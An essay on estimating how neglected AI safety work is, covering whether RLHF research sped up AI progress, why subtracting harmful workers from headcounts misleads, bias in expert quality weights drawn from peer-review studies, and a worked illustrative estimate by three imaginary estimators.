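Christiano argues that safety researchers usually cause only a small part of AI progress, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to speed it up. The 2026 count of staff at four leading companies, about 3% of whom worked on safety, allows a rough estimate. If a safety researcher accidentally contributed a tenth as much to capabilities as another employee did on purpose, the safety staff would account for about 0.3% of the companies' progress, or about 11 days of progress every ten years.

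The average could be badly wrong for a particular project. The critics' claim about ChatGPT concerns one unusually successful product, and a few such cases could account for most of the harm. An estimator should look for the largest spillovers individually before applying a small average to the other projects.

The second estimate is of when other people would have developed RLHF. Christiano said they certainly would have sooner or later, because it became more useful as models improved. His critic thought this was less certain, because ChatGPT came out long after GPT-3 and, as far as he knew, no company had built its own RLHF system in the meantime except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano answered that the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that the team's leader was also motivated by safety, and might have stopped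 if someone had convinced him that the work was speeding up AI.

A related defence is that companies would have released unsafe systems regardless. Christiano thinks that without RLHF, developers would have used cruder fixes instead of waiting for a deeper solution. The release of Bing's chatbot supports him if Microsoft did train it without RLHF. But the critic could answer that a worse product would have attracted fewer users and less investment, so AI might have advanced more slowly even if companies had released it.

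Whether others would have done the work anyway matters for its benefits as well as its harms. One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work did neither good nor harm. The reply was that doing something sooner still matters. If RLHF arrived a year early, researchers could study its failures and companies could sell better chatbots a year sooner. An estimate that counts only the extra year of benefits but all of the harms, or the reverse, will be misleading.

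Christiano himself identified a weakness in the case for RLHF's benefits. He had expected the more ambitious research that builds on RLHF to start working with fairly small models, but it needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale. If he is right, much of the head start was worth less than he had expected.

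The third estimate is of the harm from lost time. Suppose an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, with each week contributing equally.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Time lost | Added risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work | About 3 days | 0.008 |
| His critic, giving RLHF half of ChatGPT's effect | 4–8 weeks | 0.08–0.15 |
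| The same, if slower progress now would mean faster progress later | 1–2 weeks | 0.02–0.04 |

The last row uses another of Christiano's arguments. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, companies might have underestimated their models for longer, spent less, and then caught up quickly once they realised this. He thinks this catch-up would cancel most of the benefit of the delay, and the row uses a figure of three quarters. A commenter objected that people could use the delay to agree not to rush forward afterwards. Such an agreement would make the delay more valuable, but an estimator would need some reason to expect one.

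If the early work on RLHF lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points, it did more good than harm in the first and third rows, and more harm than good in the second. So people who agree about the benefits could still disagree about whether the work helped overall.

The amount of safety work lost also depends on which week is lost. Christiano argues that bringing forward public interest in AI by a week does little harm, because little work on reducing the risk was being done each week in 2018. This is right if the safety field's growth also moves forward by a week. The loss is then a week of work from when the field was small, or about 100 person-weeks if we use the upper limit 80,000 Hours gave for 2017. But if powerful AI arrives a week sooner and the field grows no faster, the lost week comes at the end, when many more people are working. Even if the field were then no larger than in the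 2025 count, the loss would be about 1,100 person-weeks.

ChatGPT probably brought some people into AI safety, so the truth is likely somewhere between these figures. They differ by a factor of 11, about as large as the disagreement over how many weeks were lost.

### Why a net count fails

Suppose someone estimates that in a field of 1,000 people, 450 do good, 450 do an equal amount of harm, and 100 do neither. Subtracting the harmful people from the helpful ones gives a net count of zero, and dividing by zero makes the problem appear infinitely neglected, even though 450 people are doing useful work on it.

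The results are just as strange when the net count is near zero. In this table, s is 1,000 units of good, and the newcomer is as useful as the average helpful person.

| Helpful people | Harmful people | Net count | Newcomer adds, dividing by the net count | Newcomer adds, dividing by the helpful people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 400 | 50 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 450 | 440 | 10 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 450 | 450 | 0 | Infinite | 2.2 |
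| 450 | 460 | −10 | −100 | 2.2 |

When 40 more people start doing harm, the net count makes a helpful newcomer look five times as valuable. When another 20 join them, it makes the same newcomer look harmful.

The mistake is to treat harmful people as if they put back the opportunities that helpful people have already taken. If H is the amount of helpful effort and D is the damage that the harmful people do, the field's total value is

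V = s ln H − D

and one more unit of helpful effort adds about s/H. The damage doesn't appear in that answer, because it lowers the total without changing what the next helpful person can do. A safety researcher whose discovery speeds up AI doesn't erase anyone else's results.

Subtracting harmful workers can make sense when they undo what others have done. If one campaign gets a law passed and another gets it repealed, passing it is once again work that others can do. In the opening example of an imaginary field of 100 people, subtracting ten people was reasonable only because each of them undid an experienced person's work.

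Even then, the opponents may undo the newcomer's work too. If they reverse half of everything the field achieves, they halve both the effective total and the newcomer's contribution. The two reductions cancel, as other changes in average quality do, so the newcomer adds what the ordinary headcount implies.

### Where to put past harm

Past damage can go into the estimate of scale because it makes the problem bigger. Suppose past safety research raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 11%. Cutting that chance by a given proportion is now worth 10% more, so s rises from 1,000 to 1,100, and a helpful newcomer to the field of 450 adds 2.4 units instead of 2.2. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the change is less than a tenth of a point.

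Lost time affects solvability instead. If the field had ten years left and the spillover took away eight weeks, the field would have about 1.5% less time. Doubling the staff might then solve roughly 1.5% less of the problem, though the loss could be greater if the last few weeks matter most.

Neither adjustment is appropriate for a recent forecast of the risk. A forecaster who gives a figure in 2026 already knows about ChatGPT and has presumably allowed for its effect on the speed of AI development, so raising the forecast again would count the same damage twice. The adjustments are needed only when the estimates of risk and remaining time predate the damage.

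Subtracting harm adjusts only the estimate of how much good a helpful person could do now. It makes a field that has made things worse look slightly more deserving of help, which can seem too forgiving. But past harm is also a reason to doubt that the next person will be helpful, and that doubt belongs in the estimate of what that person would contribute.

### Crowding out

Safety research can also do harm without speeding up AI, by drawing people and money away from something better. Dickens suspects that experiments on today's models, which he doesn't think will help much with superintelligence, crowd out more important long-term work. He says he is less sure of this than of the harm from commercialisation.

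Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in the same discussion. He thinks it is very hard for work on AI safety to have no effect, because even nonsense distracts people. He says it is also easy to do harm by exaggerating one's results and encouraging people who are desperate for signs of progress. If he is right, almost all the people who get a weight of zero for useless work should get a negative weight instead.

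Some of this harm already lowers the headcount. Suppose 600 people run experiments on current models and 100 do long-term work, but 150 would do long-term work if there were no experiments. The count of long-term effort is already 50 lower because of the experiments, so subtracting another 50 would count the loss twice.

Crowding out does matter to someone deciding whether to become the 601st experimenter. On average, each of the 600 has displaced a twelfth of a long-term researcher. If s for long-term work is 1,000, the next long-term researcher adds 1,000/100, or ten units, so displacing a twelfth of one loses about 0.8 units. The new experimenter has to contribute more than that to do net good.

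The opposite can happen too. One interpretability researcher, replying to the hippos case study, thought that persuading capabilities researchers to switch to interpretability was a win for alignment, even if some of their results helped capabilities. They would otherwise have worked on capabilities full time. A visible line of research may also attract donors who wouldn't have funded anything else in the field.

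To tell which effect is larger, an estimator could ask recent recruits what they would have done otherwise, and ask grantmakers which applications they turned down to fund the experiments. Without such evidence, it is better to assume zero crowding out and test how other values change the answer than to choose a figure because the experiments seem unimpressive.

### Uncertainty about the sign

The remaining question is whether the next person will help or do harm. When Dickens pointed out that the career calculator ignored harm, Hazem suggested a simple correction. There might be a 90% chance that doubling the staff cuts the risk from AI by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected change is

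(0.9 × 10%) − (0.1 × 10%) = 8%

so a doubling is still expected to cut the risk, but by 8% instead of 10%.

If returns are logarithmic, the next average person to join a field of 1,109 would be expected to cut the risk by about 0.010% of its current level, compared with 0.013% if harm were impossible. The difference is about 0.2 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, so a modest chance of harm hardly affects the comparison between AI safety and other causes.

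The result is much more sensitive to other assumptions. In each row below, the extra staff cut the risk by 10% if they help.

| Chance that they do harm | Rise in risk if they do | Expected cut | Expected cut if people find out first and stay away when they would do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 6% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

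With Hazem's numbers, knowing in advance whether the work will help or harm raises the expected cut only from 8% to 9%. If the chance of harm is 40%, knowing this triples the expected cut. Someone who thinks the field has done nearly as much harm as good should therefore give high priority to finding out which work is harmful, even if that delays joining the field.

Mo Putera drew a similar lesson from a cost-effectiveness model made by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By default, the model gives a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If the project has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it is good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of doing good and a 1.1% chance of doing harm, so its expected value is negative if the harm would be more than 2.3 times as large as the good. Putera thought that people who are at all averse to risk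 should make it a priority to work out whether a project's effect would be good or harmful.

These defaults are almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. Rethink Priorities' model treats no effect as by far the most likely result, while he thinks that having a neutral impact is very hard and that "all of the difficulty" is in making one's impact positive. The difference may come partly from counting different effects. A small project may waste other researchers' attention without ever changing whether humanity survives, which is what the model is meant to measure.

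For risk-averse people, it also matters whether the uncertainty is about the whole field or about individuals. In Hazem's example it is about the whole field, so the new staff as a group either lower the risk or raise it. If each newcomer had a separate 10% chance of doing harm, doubling the staff would almost certainly cut the risk by close to 8%. The expected value is the same, but in Hazem's example there is a one in ten chance of making things worse, however many people join.

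The field probably contains both kinds of uncertainty. If research on current models speeds up AI, hundreds of people may be doing harm for the same reason. But newcomers can choose their topics and sometimes whether to publish. One critic in the hippos discussion thought that interpretability would do more good if it focused on what models value, because those discoveries would be less useful for improving capabilities. The average chance of harm across all interpretability research wouldn't apply to someone who follows this advice.

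Hazem wondered whether the 90% and 10% were too crude. Dickens wasn't sure, but thought the inputs mattered less than having an explanation. He advised against starting a career in AI safety without a theory of why past work did harm and a plan for avoiding more of it. For example, someone who thinks past work did harm because RLHF made chatbots easier to sell would assign a high chance of harm to a project that makes AI agents more reliable for customers, and a low chance to a theoretical project that no company could use.

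## Checking whether a discount is self-serving

Quality weights depend on the judgement of someone who often has something to gain from the total. That is a reason to check the weights more carefully than a figure nobody has a stake in, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Who gains from a small count and who from a large one

A small count helps anyone raising money or recruiting for AI safety, because halving the count in the three-factor formula doubles the apparent value of the next dollar or worker. A camp within the field can gain similarly by leaving out everyone else's research, which makes its own look scarce. Newcomers can also fool themselves. A graduate who has decided to work on AI safety may like hearing that only a few dozen people do anything useful, because it makes their own career look more important.

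Other people gain from a large count. An AI company can cite a large safety staff to argue that it has the danger under control and needs no new regulation. The companies that disputed Olson's 2026 headcount all called it too low. Sceptics who would rather see donations go to global health can use a large count to argue that AI safety already has enough people.

Some organisations benefit from both. A training programme might tell donors that the field has very few researchers and tell applicants that it is growing fast, and both statements could be true.

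Knowing who benefits from a count doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on AI safety, so a small count helps its case, but its published figure has risen from under 100 to a few thousand since 2017.

The easiest way to shrink a count is to narrow the problem. 80,000 Hours warns about this kind of motivated redefinition and advises people to describe the scope clearly before they score anything. For global health, that means deciding which diseases and countries to include. In AI safety, McAleese's 2025 list has 1,109 people in the whole field, 620 in technical research and 122 in interpretability. Someone could choose among these totals after seeing which gives the most convenient answer.

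A narrow boundary can also be sensible, as when *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends counting effort by solution. A narrow boundary is more suspicious when someone draws it around a favoured cause but draws a broad one around its rival, for example by comparing the 122 interpretability researchers with everyone who works on climate change.

### Krueger's objection

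In 2023 David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, wrote the comment on *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* that questioned the idea of working "directly" on existential risk. He also thought emphasising neglectedness was somewhat likely to be counterproductive, especially if people did it carelessly, because it fosters an "us-vs-them" mindset and discounts researchers outside the group. Concern about powerful AI was already growing among AI researchers, and he wanted to welcome them rather than accidentally tell them they didn't count.

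Krueger also thought that what little agreement existed about which work is useful came partly from the community's insularity. If he is right, a count that uses the community's own definition of useful work may partly measure membership in the community.

Some of this is about accuracy, which an estimator can address by giving outsiders a relevance weight. The rest is about the effect of publishing a small number, which could drive away potential allies even if it is right. That is a good reason to describe the count carefully, for example as "400 people working full time on existential risk" instead of "the only 400 people who care", but not to change it. Somebody who rounds up to be welcoming is letting their wishes decide the answer, as is somebody who rounds down to raise money.

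In *When the Experts Are Biased*, the economist Danielle Li told Love about a similar danger in medical research. A scientist who expects a funder to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. Li's scenario was hypothetical, so it shows only that the deterrent effect is plausible.

Krueger still wanted people to judge research, but with clearer ideas about which work is especially useful for reducing existential risk, agreement on this beyond the community, and stronger incentives to focus on it. Hilton, who made the estimate, said his range of 200 to 1,000 people allowed for doubt about his own decisions on whom to include. This partly answers Krueger, though Hilton also decided which definitions were plausible enough to allow for.

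### How experts judge rivals and neighbours

Researchers have studied this kind of bias in journals and in medical research funding. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short fictitious paper to 75 referees for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. The paper described an experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity after someone rewards them for it and then stops. Behaviourists strongly denied that rewards had this effect.

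All the referees read the same introduction and methods. One group read results that supported the behaviourist position, and another read the same results with two labels swapped, so that they contradicted that position. A third group saw no results. Two more groups read ambiguous results and usually recommended rejection. Mahoney received 67 reviews and scored the ratings from 0 to 6.

| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results |
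|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The error was an accident. The paper said the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Three of the 12 referees who read welcome results noticed the error, compared with ten of the 14 who read unwelcome ones.

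Part of this behaviour is defensible, because a result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence is more likely to be mistaken and so deserves a closer look. But a referee who looks closely only at unwelcome papers will find more faults in them even if they are no worse than the others.

Referees might also prefer positive findings. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each read one of two versions of a paper, identical except that one reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. A preference for positive findings can't fully explain Mahoney's result, because his welcome and unwelcome versions both reported a clear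 difference between groups of children.

Experts may favour work in their own area as well as results they agree with. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied committees of scientists who score grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and found that they were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft by Li (2013), linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them. It treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, because better scientists get more citations and a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. For some applicants, more of those reviewers were permanent committee members,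 who have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality.

Li measured quality by later publications and citations, including those of applicants who didn't get the grant. By this measure, the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

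Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that experts gave lower scores to research proposals close to their own work. At an American medical school, 142 evaluators each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from a set of 150, without knowing who had written them. The closest proposals scored about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones.

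Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that the evaluators were protecting themselves from competitors. If they were, the penalty should have been especially large for work very close to their own, or for close work that was also highly novel. Instead, the penalty grew steadily with closeness, and nearly all the evaluators applied it. The team thinks the penalty arises because specialists notice more faults.

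The two studies may disagree because they measured different kinds of closeness. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and had cited that person's work. The medical school's evaluators saw no names and were close to the work only in subject. AI safety researchers could therefore be generous to allies they cite and strict with strangers who study the same topic.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that the most novel proposals scored lower. They suspect that experts misunderstand ideas outside the established approach, but couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

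Individual experts' opinions are often unreliable even without bias. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that they differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two AI safety researchers could similarly find the same faults in a project, but one might give it a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

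All the applications in that experiment had eventually won funding, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes. The reviewers were separating good proposals from excellent ones, which is harder than finding the bad ones.

Evidence from a wider range of applications is more encouraging. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65, below the usual threshold of 0.75 for good reliability. A reliability of 1 would mean that differences between applications explained all the variation in scores. Hesselberg and colleagues add that some disagreement is useful, because reviewers who are too alike may miss the same faults.

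Experts may not realise how much their colleagues disagree with them. Mahoney's referees predicted that their agreement on whether to publish would be 0.72, but it was 0.30. Someone who claims that every serious researcher thinks an agenda is useless may be making the same mistake.

### What applies to AI safety

People in AI safety probably also search harder for faults in unwelcome work, because some camps in the field have strong theoretical commitments too. A researcher who doubts that experiments on current models can help may notice problems in an experiment that they would miss in theoretical work. It is less clear whether people in AI safety favour researchers in areas close to their own or judge them more harshly, since the medical studies found both.

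The size of the bias in grant review doesn't apply to quality weights. A one-point penalty on a ten-point scale turns a six into a five, which would reduce a quality weight by about a sixth, but estimates of quality weights often differ by a factor of ten or more. Grant reviewers also read the proposals they score, while someone weighting a whole field may assign numbers to hundreds of people whose work they have never seen.

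There is also no agreed way to check the weights afterwards. Li was able to compare reviewers' decisions with later citations, but citations in AI safety may mostly reflect which camp is larger. We therefore can't assume that expertise outweighs bias in AI safety the way it seems to at the NIH.

### Why convenience doesn't make a discount wrong

A discount can be convenient for the person who applies it and still be correct. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an agenda is useless. A rival who would gain from a low weight calls useless agendas useless 90% of the time, and useful ones useless 60% of the time. Hearing the rival call the agenda useless should raise the probability from 30% to 39%. A neutral judge who is equally good at spotting useless agendas, but wrongly condemns useful ones only 20% of the time, would raise it to 66%. The rival's opinion is therefore weaker evidence than the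 judge's, but it should still count for something. If the rival gives reasons, other people can check them without trusting the rival.

Refusing to judge is also a mistake, because a raw headcount still gives full weight to everyone on the list and none to anyone else. Keeping all 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre in McAleese's total just because advocates would welcome a smaller total would preserve a likely error.

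### Checks an estimator can make alone

One check is to write down the reason for a discount as a general rule, then apply it to your own work and to rival causes. Suppose an advocate gives AI safety researchers an average weight of 0.1 because few of them can show that they have made a disaster less likely. This reduces McAleese's count of 1,109 people to an effective total of 111. A rival cause with 2,000 people, if not discounted, now looks 18 times as crowded instead of 1.8 times. But most people working on the rival cause may not be able to show this either. If the same rule gives them an average weight of 0.2, their effective total is 400, and the rival cause looks 3.6 times as crowded.

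The advocate's own project might also get 0.1 under this rule. If the advocate replies that it needs more time, the rule should make the same allowance for all young projects.

Another check is to choose the weights before seeing the total. Suppose an estimate involves four decisions, each with two defensible answers that change the total by a factor of 1.5. Always picking the lower answer gives a total about a fifth as large as always picking the higher one.

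Hesselberg and colleagues published their research plan before analysing their data. In it, they predicted that hand-picked experts would agree with one another more than ordinary panel members did, but the experts agreed slightly less. Because the prediction was on record, readers could see that it had failed. For a headcount, one person could choose the weights for each kind of work and record the date, while another counts the people. If a weight later looks wrong, they should correct it and publish the totals before and after the change.

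This won't help much if the estimator already knows which groups are large. Mahoney suggested asking referees to judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing its results. Similarly, an estimator could describe each project to the judges without naming its authors or their camp. But Mahoney's referees hardly agreed about methods (0.03), so hiding this information may reduce bias without making the judgements reliable.

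Estimators can also say in advance what result would raise a weight. One of the referees who saw no results wrote that the paper would be worth publishing only if the rewarded children's performance got worse. Behaviourists didn't want that result, and the referee committed to this standard before knowing whether the paper met it.

For example, someone who gives work on evaluations a weight of 0.1 could promise to raise it to 0.4 if an evaluation leads a company to cancel a dangerous model by the end of 2027. McAleese's list has 100 people in this category, so their effective effort would rise from the equivalent of 10 people to 40. The estimator should also say what would lower the weight they give their own agenda. If no result could change a weight, that weight probably depends on an assumption about the whole problem, and the estimator should state how likely that assumption is.

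### Checks that need other people

The people whose work an estimator discounts should have a chance to state their case. They won't always ask for a higher number. When members of two centres corrected McAleese's 2025 count, one correction raised the figure for CHAI and the other lowered the figure for the Leverhulme Centre.

Still, these groups have a stake in the answer, so it is better to ask them for facts than for a weight. Suppose an estimator gives 40 academics a weight of 0.1 because no safety team seems to use their work. The academics then name three methods that they say safety teams use, and the estimator can look for those methods in the teams' papers. If two of the claims are correct, a weight of 0.3 might be fairer and would add eight people to the effective effort. Publishing the academics' reply next to the weight lets readers reach a different conclusion.

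Another option is to have outsiders set the weights, since they have less to gain, although they also know less. Li's 3% suggests that the NIH would lose only a little by excluding the closest experts, but the remaining reviewers would still be scientists in related areas. The choice of judge can also change the ranking a lot. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, relying on the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. As a compromise, researchers from each camp could explain their work to machine learning researchers outside AI safety, who would then set the weights.

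The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of judges needed. If one judge's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.30, Mahoney's figure, the average rating of seven judges has a reliability of 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that typical grant reviews would need between 6 and 15 judges. Averaging removes only errors that differ from judge to judge, so seven people from the same circle could still share a bias.

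Letting judges talk can hide this problem. Carnes and Pier (2017), both from the team that ran the NIH scoring experiment, reported agreement of 0.08 among individual reviewers, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within each panel but −0.05 between panels. An estimator should collect scores before any discussion and use at least two panels that don't meet. If one panel gives an agenda 0.6 and the other 0.1, the report should include both scores.

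Outsiders may find it easier to agree about weak work than about the best work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top ones. This is partly because scores below the funding threshold covered a much wider range than scores above it. Even so, an estimator should be cautious if most of a field's effective effort comes from a few people whom one judge weighted very highly.

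The last check is to compare your discount with the one your critics would apply to you. Suppose people in Camp A think their work is worth ten times as much per person as Camp B's, and people in Camp B think the reverse. Either discount could be due to loyalty. If outsiders who have studied both camps think Camp A's work is worth three times as much, Camp A is right that its work is worth more but exaggerates the difference. Camp A should then raise its weight for Camp B from 0.1 to about 0.33. If Camp B has 300 people, this raises their effective effort from 30 to about 100.

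Comparing each side's reasons for discounting the other's work can also help. Academics and independent researchers, for example, each have trouble following the other group's writing. An independent researcher who thinks academics should read more blog posts before judging should also read more academic papers.

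## A full estimate for AI safety, worked through and reported

Three imaginary estimators want to know how much one more person would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Ana counts everyone in the field, Ben trusts empirical safety work, and Clara trusts only foundational theory. All three start from the same headcount. Their weights, the ranges around those weights, and the results are illustrative.

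### Counting and discounting

McAleese's 2025 count has 1,109 full-time equivalents, 620 technical and 489 non-technical. Of the technical staff, 12 do foundational theory and most of the other 608 do empirical work.

All three estimators add 50% (range 0–100%) to allow for people the count missed. The top of the range is the largest undercount suggested by a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the revised version of McAleese's post.

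| | 2025 count | With 50% added |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical technical staff | 608 | 912 |
| Foundational theorists | 12 | 18 |
| Non-technical staff | 489 | 734 |
| Total | 1,109 | 1,664 |

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a rough check on the first two rows. It estimates how many people work on most research agendas, based on about two hours' work on each agenda. Its estimates are over 500 people "in some sense" on iterative alignment (improving models by adjusting their output), 100–200 on reverse engineering models, and at least 100 each on safeguards, tests of capabilities and red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses). These five agendas alone add up to at least 900 people.

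That is close to 912, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same people can appear under several agendas, so the sum counts some of them more than once. The 500 also come from the teams that turn trained models into products at most AI companies, and much of their work may have little to do with extinction.

For theory, Arb Research gives figures for eight agendas, which add up to 14–73 people. The top of that range is probably too high. Six of the eight agendas are listed at 1–10 people each. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), gave the same range for another theory agenda, and the person leading it replied that the true figure was about two. If the six agendas also had two people each, the total would be 20–25, so the estimators' 18 may be slightly low.

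They then choose these weights, with ranges in brackets:

| Illustrative weight | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of empirical work | 1 | 0.8 (0.6–1) | 0.8 (0.6–1) |
| Relevance of non-technical work | 1 | 0.25 (0.1–0.5) | 0.25 (0.1–0.5) |
| Agenda weight for theory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agenda weight for everything else | 1 | 1 | 0 (0–0.05) |
| Average ability | 1 | 0.4 (0.25–0.7) | 0.4 (0.25–0.7) |
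| **Effective effort** | **1,664 (1,109–2,218)** | **365 (103–1,190)** | **7.2 (3–76)** |

The 0.25 for non-technical work comes from a member of the Leverhulme Centre, who estimated it for that centre alone. The 0.4 for ability assumes that safety researchers differ as much as Norwegian faculty do, and that an average member of the most productive fifth counts as 1. That weight would be about 0.7 if most of the difference were luck, and 0.25 if the top fifth did 80% of the work.

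For Ben, the calculation is (912 × 0.8 + 734 × 0.25) × 0.4, or 365. For Clara it is 18 × 0.4, or 7.2. The low end of each range uses all the lowest values and the high end uses all the highest, and either combination is unlikely to happen by chance. Even so, Clara's highest total is below Ben's lowest.

### From a total to the value of one more person

80,000 Hours scores a problem 16 for scale if solving it would reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and 6 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it, which matters for theoretical research, where success might come all at once.

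Suppose all three estimators use 16 and 6 and add their own neglectedness scores. The sum converts back into the effect of one more person. At 28 points, that person lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or 10 chances in a million.

| Illustrative result | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness score | 5.6 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Sum of the three scores | 27.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
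| Risk removed by one more person, in a million | 6.0 | 27 | 1,390 |

Clara's answer is 231 times Ana's, and that difference of 4.7 points is too large to be a close call. But 80,000 Hours recommends the conversion mainly as a sanity check, and Clara's figure fails it. If one more researcher removes 1,390 chances in a million, seven more remove about one percentage point, which is a tenth of the whole risk. Few people who think the theory is very hard would expect that much from seven researchers.

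### Applying the weights to the newcomer and to solvability

Clara's figure is so high partly because she discounted the existing theorists for ability but not the person joining them. Her 1,390 applies to a newcomer from the top fifth, while Ana's 6.0 applies to an average one.

Two example newcomers allow a like-for-like comparison. The first has average ability and does the work the estimator favours, so Ben and Clara give this person a weight of 0.4. Ana has no favourite and gives everyone 1. The second is an average member of the whole field, whose weight is the estimator's effective effort divided by 1,664, which is 0.22 for Ben and 0.004 for Clara.

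Solvability needs the same treatment, because each estimator would be doubling a different amount. Suppose they agree that 1,664 more people of average ability, all doing useful work, would solve 10% of the problem.

For Ana, those 1,664 people double the field. Ben thinks the current field is equivalent to 913 people of average ability doing useful work, so adding 1,664 would multiply it by 2.8. That is about one and a half doublings, and on the logarithmic curve each doubling solves 6.7% of the problem. Clara's count would rise from 18 theorists to 1,682, or about six and a half doublings, so each doubling solves only 1.5%.

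The next table gives the risk removed by one more person, in chances per million, as the estimators make each correction. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Ana | Ben | Clara | Clara's answer divided by Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 6.0 | 27 | 1,390 | 231 |
| **Newcomer on the favoured agenda** | | | | |
| Newcomer weighted | 6.0 | 11 | 556 | 92 |
| Newcomer weighted and solvability corrected | 6.0 | 7.3 | 85 | 14 |
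| **Average newcomer to the field** | | | | |
| Newcomer weighted | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Newcomer weighted and solvability corrected | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

For someone joining the favoured agenda, the gap between Ana and Clara shrinks from 4.7 points to 2.3, which makes the comparison close. Weighting the newcomer for ability removes 0.8 points, and correcting solvability removes 1.6. Ben, whose count was less than a quarter of Ana's, ends up only about 20% above her.

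For an average newcomer, weighting the person for quality too removes the gap completely, because average quality cancels out. Correcting solvability then reverses the order. Clara thinks only about one in 92 people in the field does anything useful, so she should expect little from adding more people like them. She can use her low count to argue for hiring theorists, but not for expanding AI safety in general, because her weights give the weakest case of the three for that.

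### What the remaining gap depends on

The remaining gap arises entirely because Clara counts only theory, but its size also depends on her other inputs. The table below shows how her estimate of a new theorist's value moves from its starting figure of 85 in a million with each change to a single input. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Risk removed by a new theorist, in a million | Highest divided by lowest |
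|---|---|---|---|
| Average ability in the field | 0.25–0.7 | 85 throughout | 1 |
| People missed by the count | 0–100% | 117–68 | 1.7 |
| Weight for everything except theory | 0–0.05 | 85–33 | 2.6 |
| New theorist's ability, compared with the average theorist's | 0.5–2.5 times | 42–212 | 5 |
| Probability that only theory matters | 10–100% | 8.5–85 | 10 |
| Share of the problem that 1,664 theorists would solve | 1–30% | 8.5–255 | 30 |

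Average ability makes no difference because it cancels out, and the number of people missing from the headcount makes little difference. An estimator would learn less about what to do from a month spent improving the headcount than from a day spent considering what a much larger group of theorists could achieve.

If 1,664 theorists would solve only 1% of the problem instead of 10%, a new theorist is worth 8.5 in a million to Clara, close to Ana's 6.0 and Ben's 7.3. Soares, who shares much of Clara's view, expected the research he valued to take a century at its recent pace, which supports a figure near the bottom of the range. But the calculation assumes that returns are logarithmic from 18 people to 1,682. If returns are higher when a field is very small, as Cotton-Barratt expects, the estimate of 85 in a million could be too low.

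Clara also has to estimate how likely she is to be right. Suppose either only theory matters, in which case a new theorist is worth 85, or only the work Ben values matters, in which case a new empirical researcher is worth 7.3. A newcomer who would be average at either should choose theory if the probability that only theory matters is above 8%. If 1,664 theorists would solve only 1% of the problem, that threshold rises to 46%.

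If Ben and Clara agree that the chance is between 8% and 46%, they should spend their time arguing about how much progress more theorists would make.

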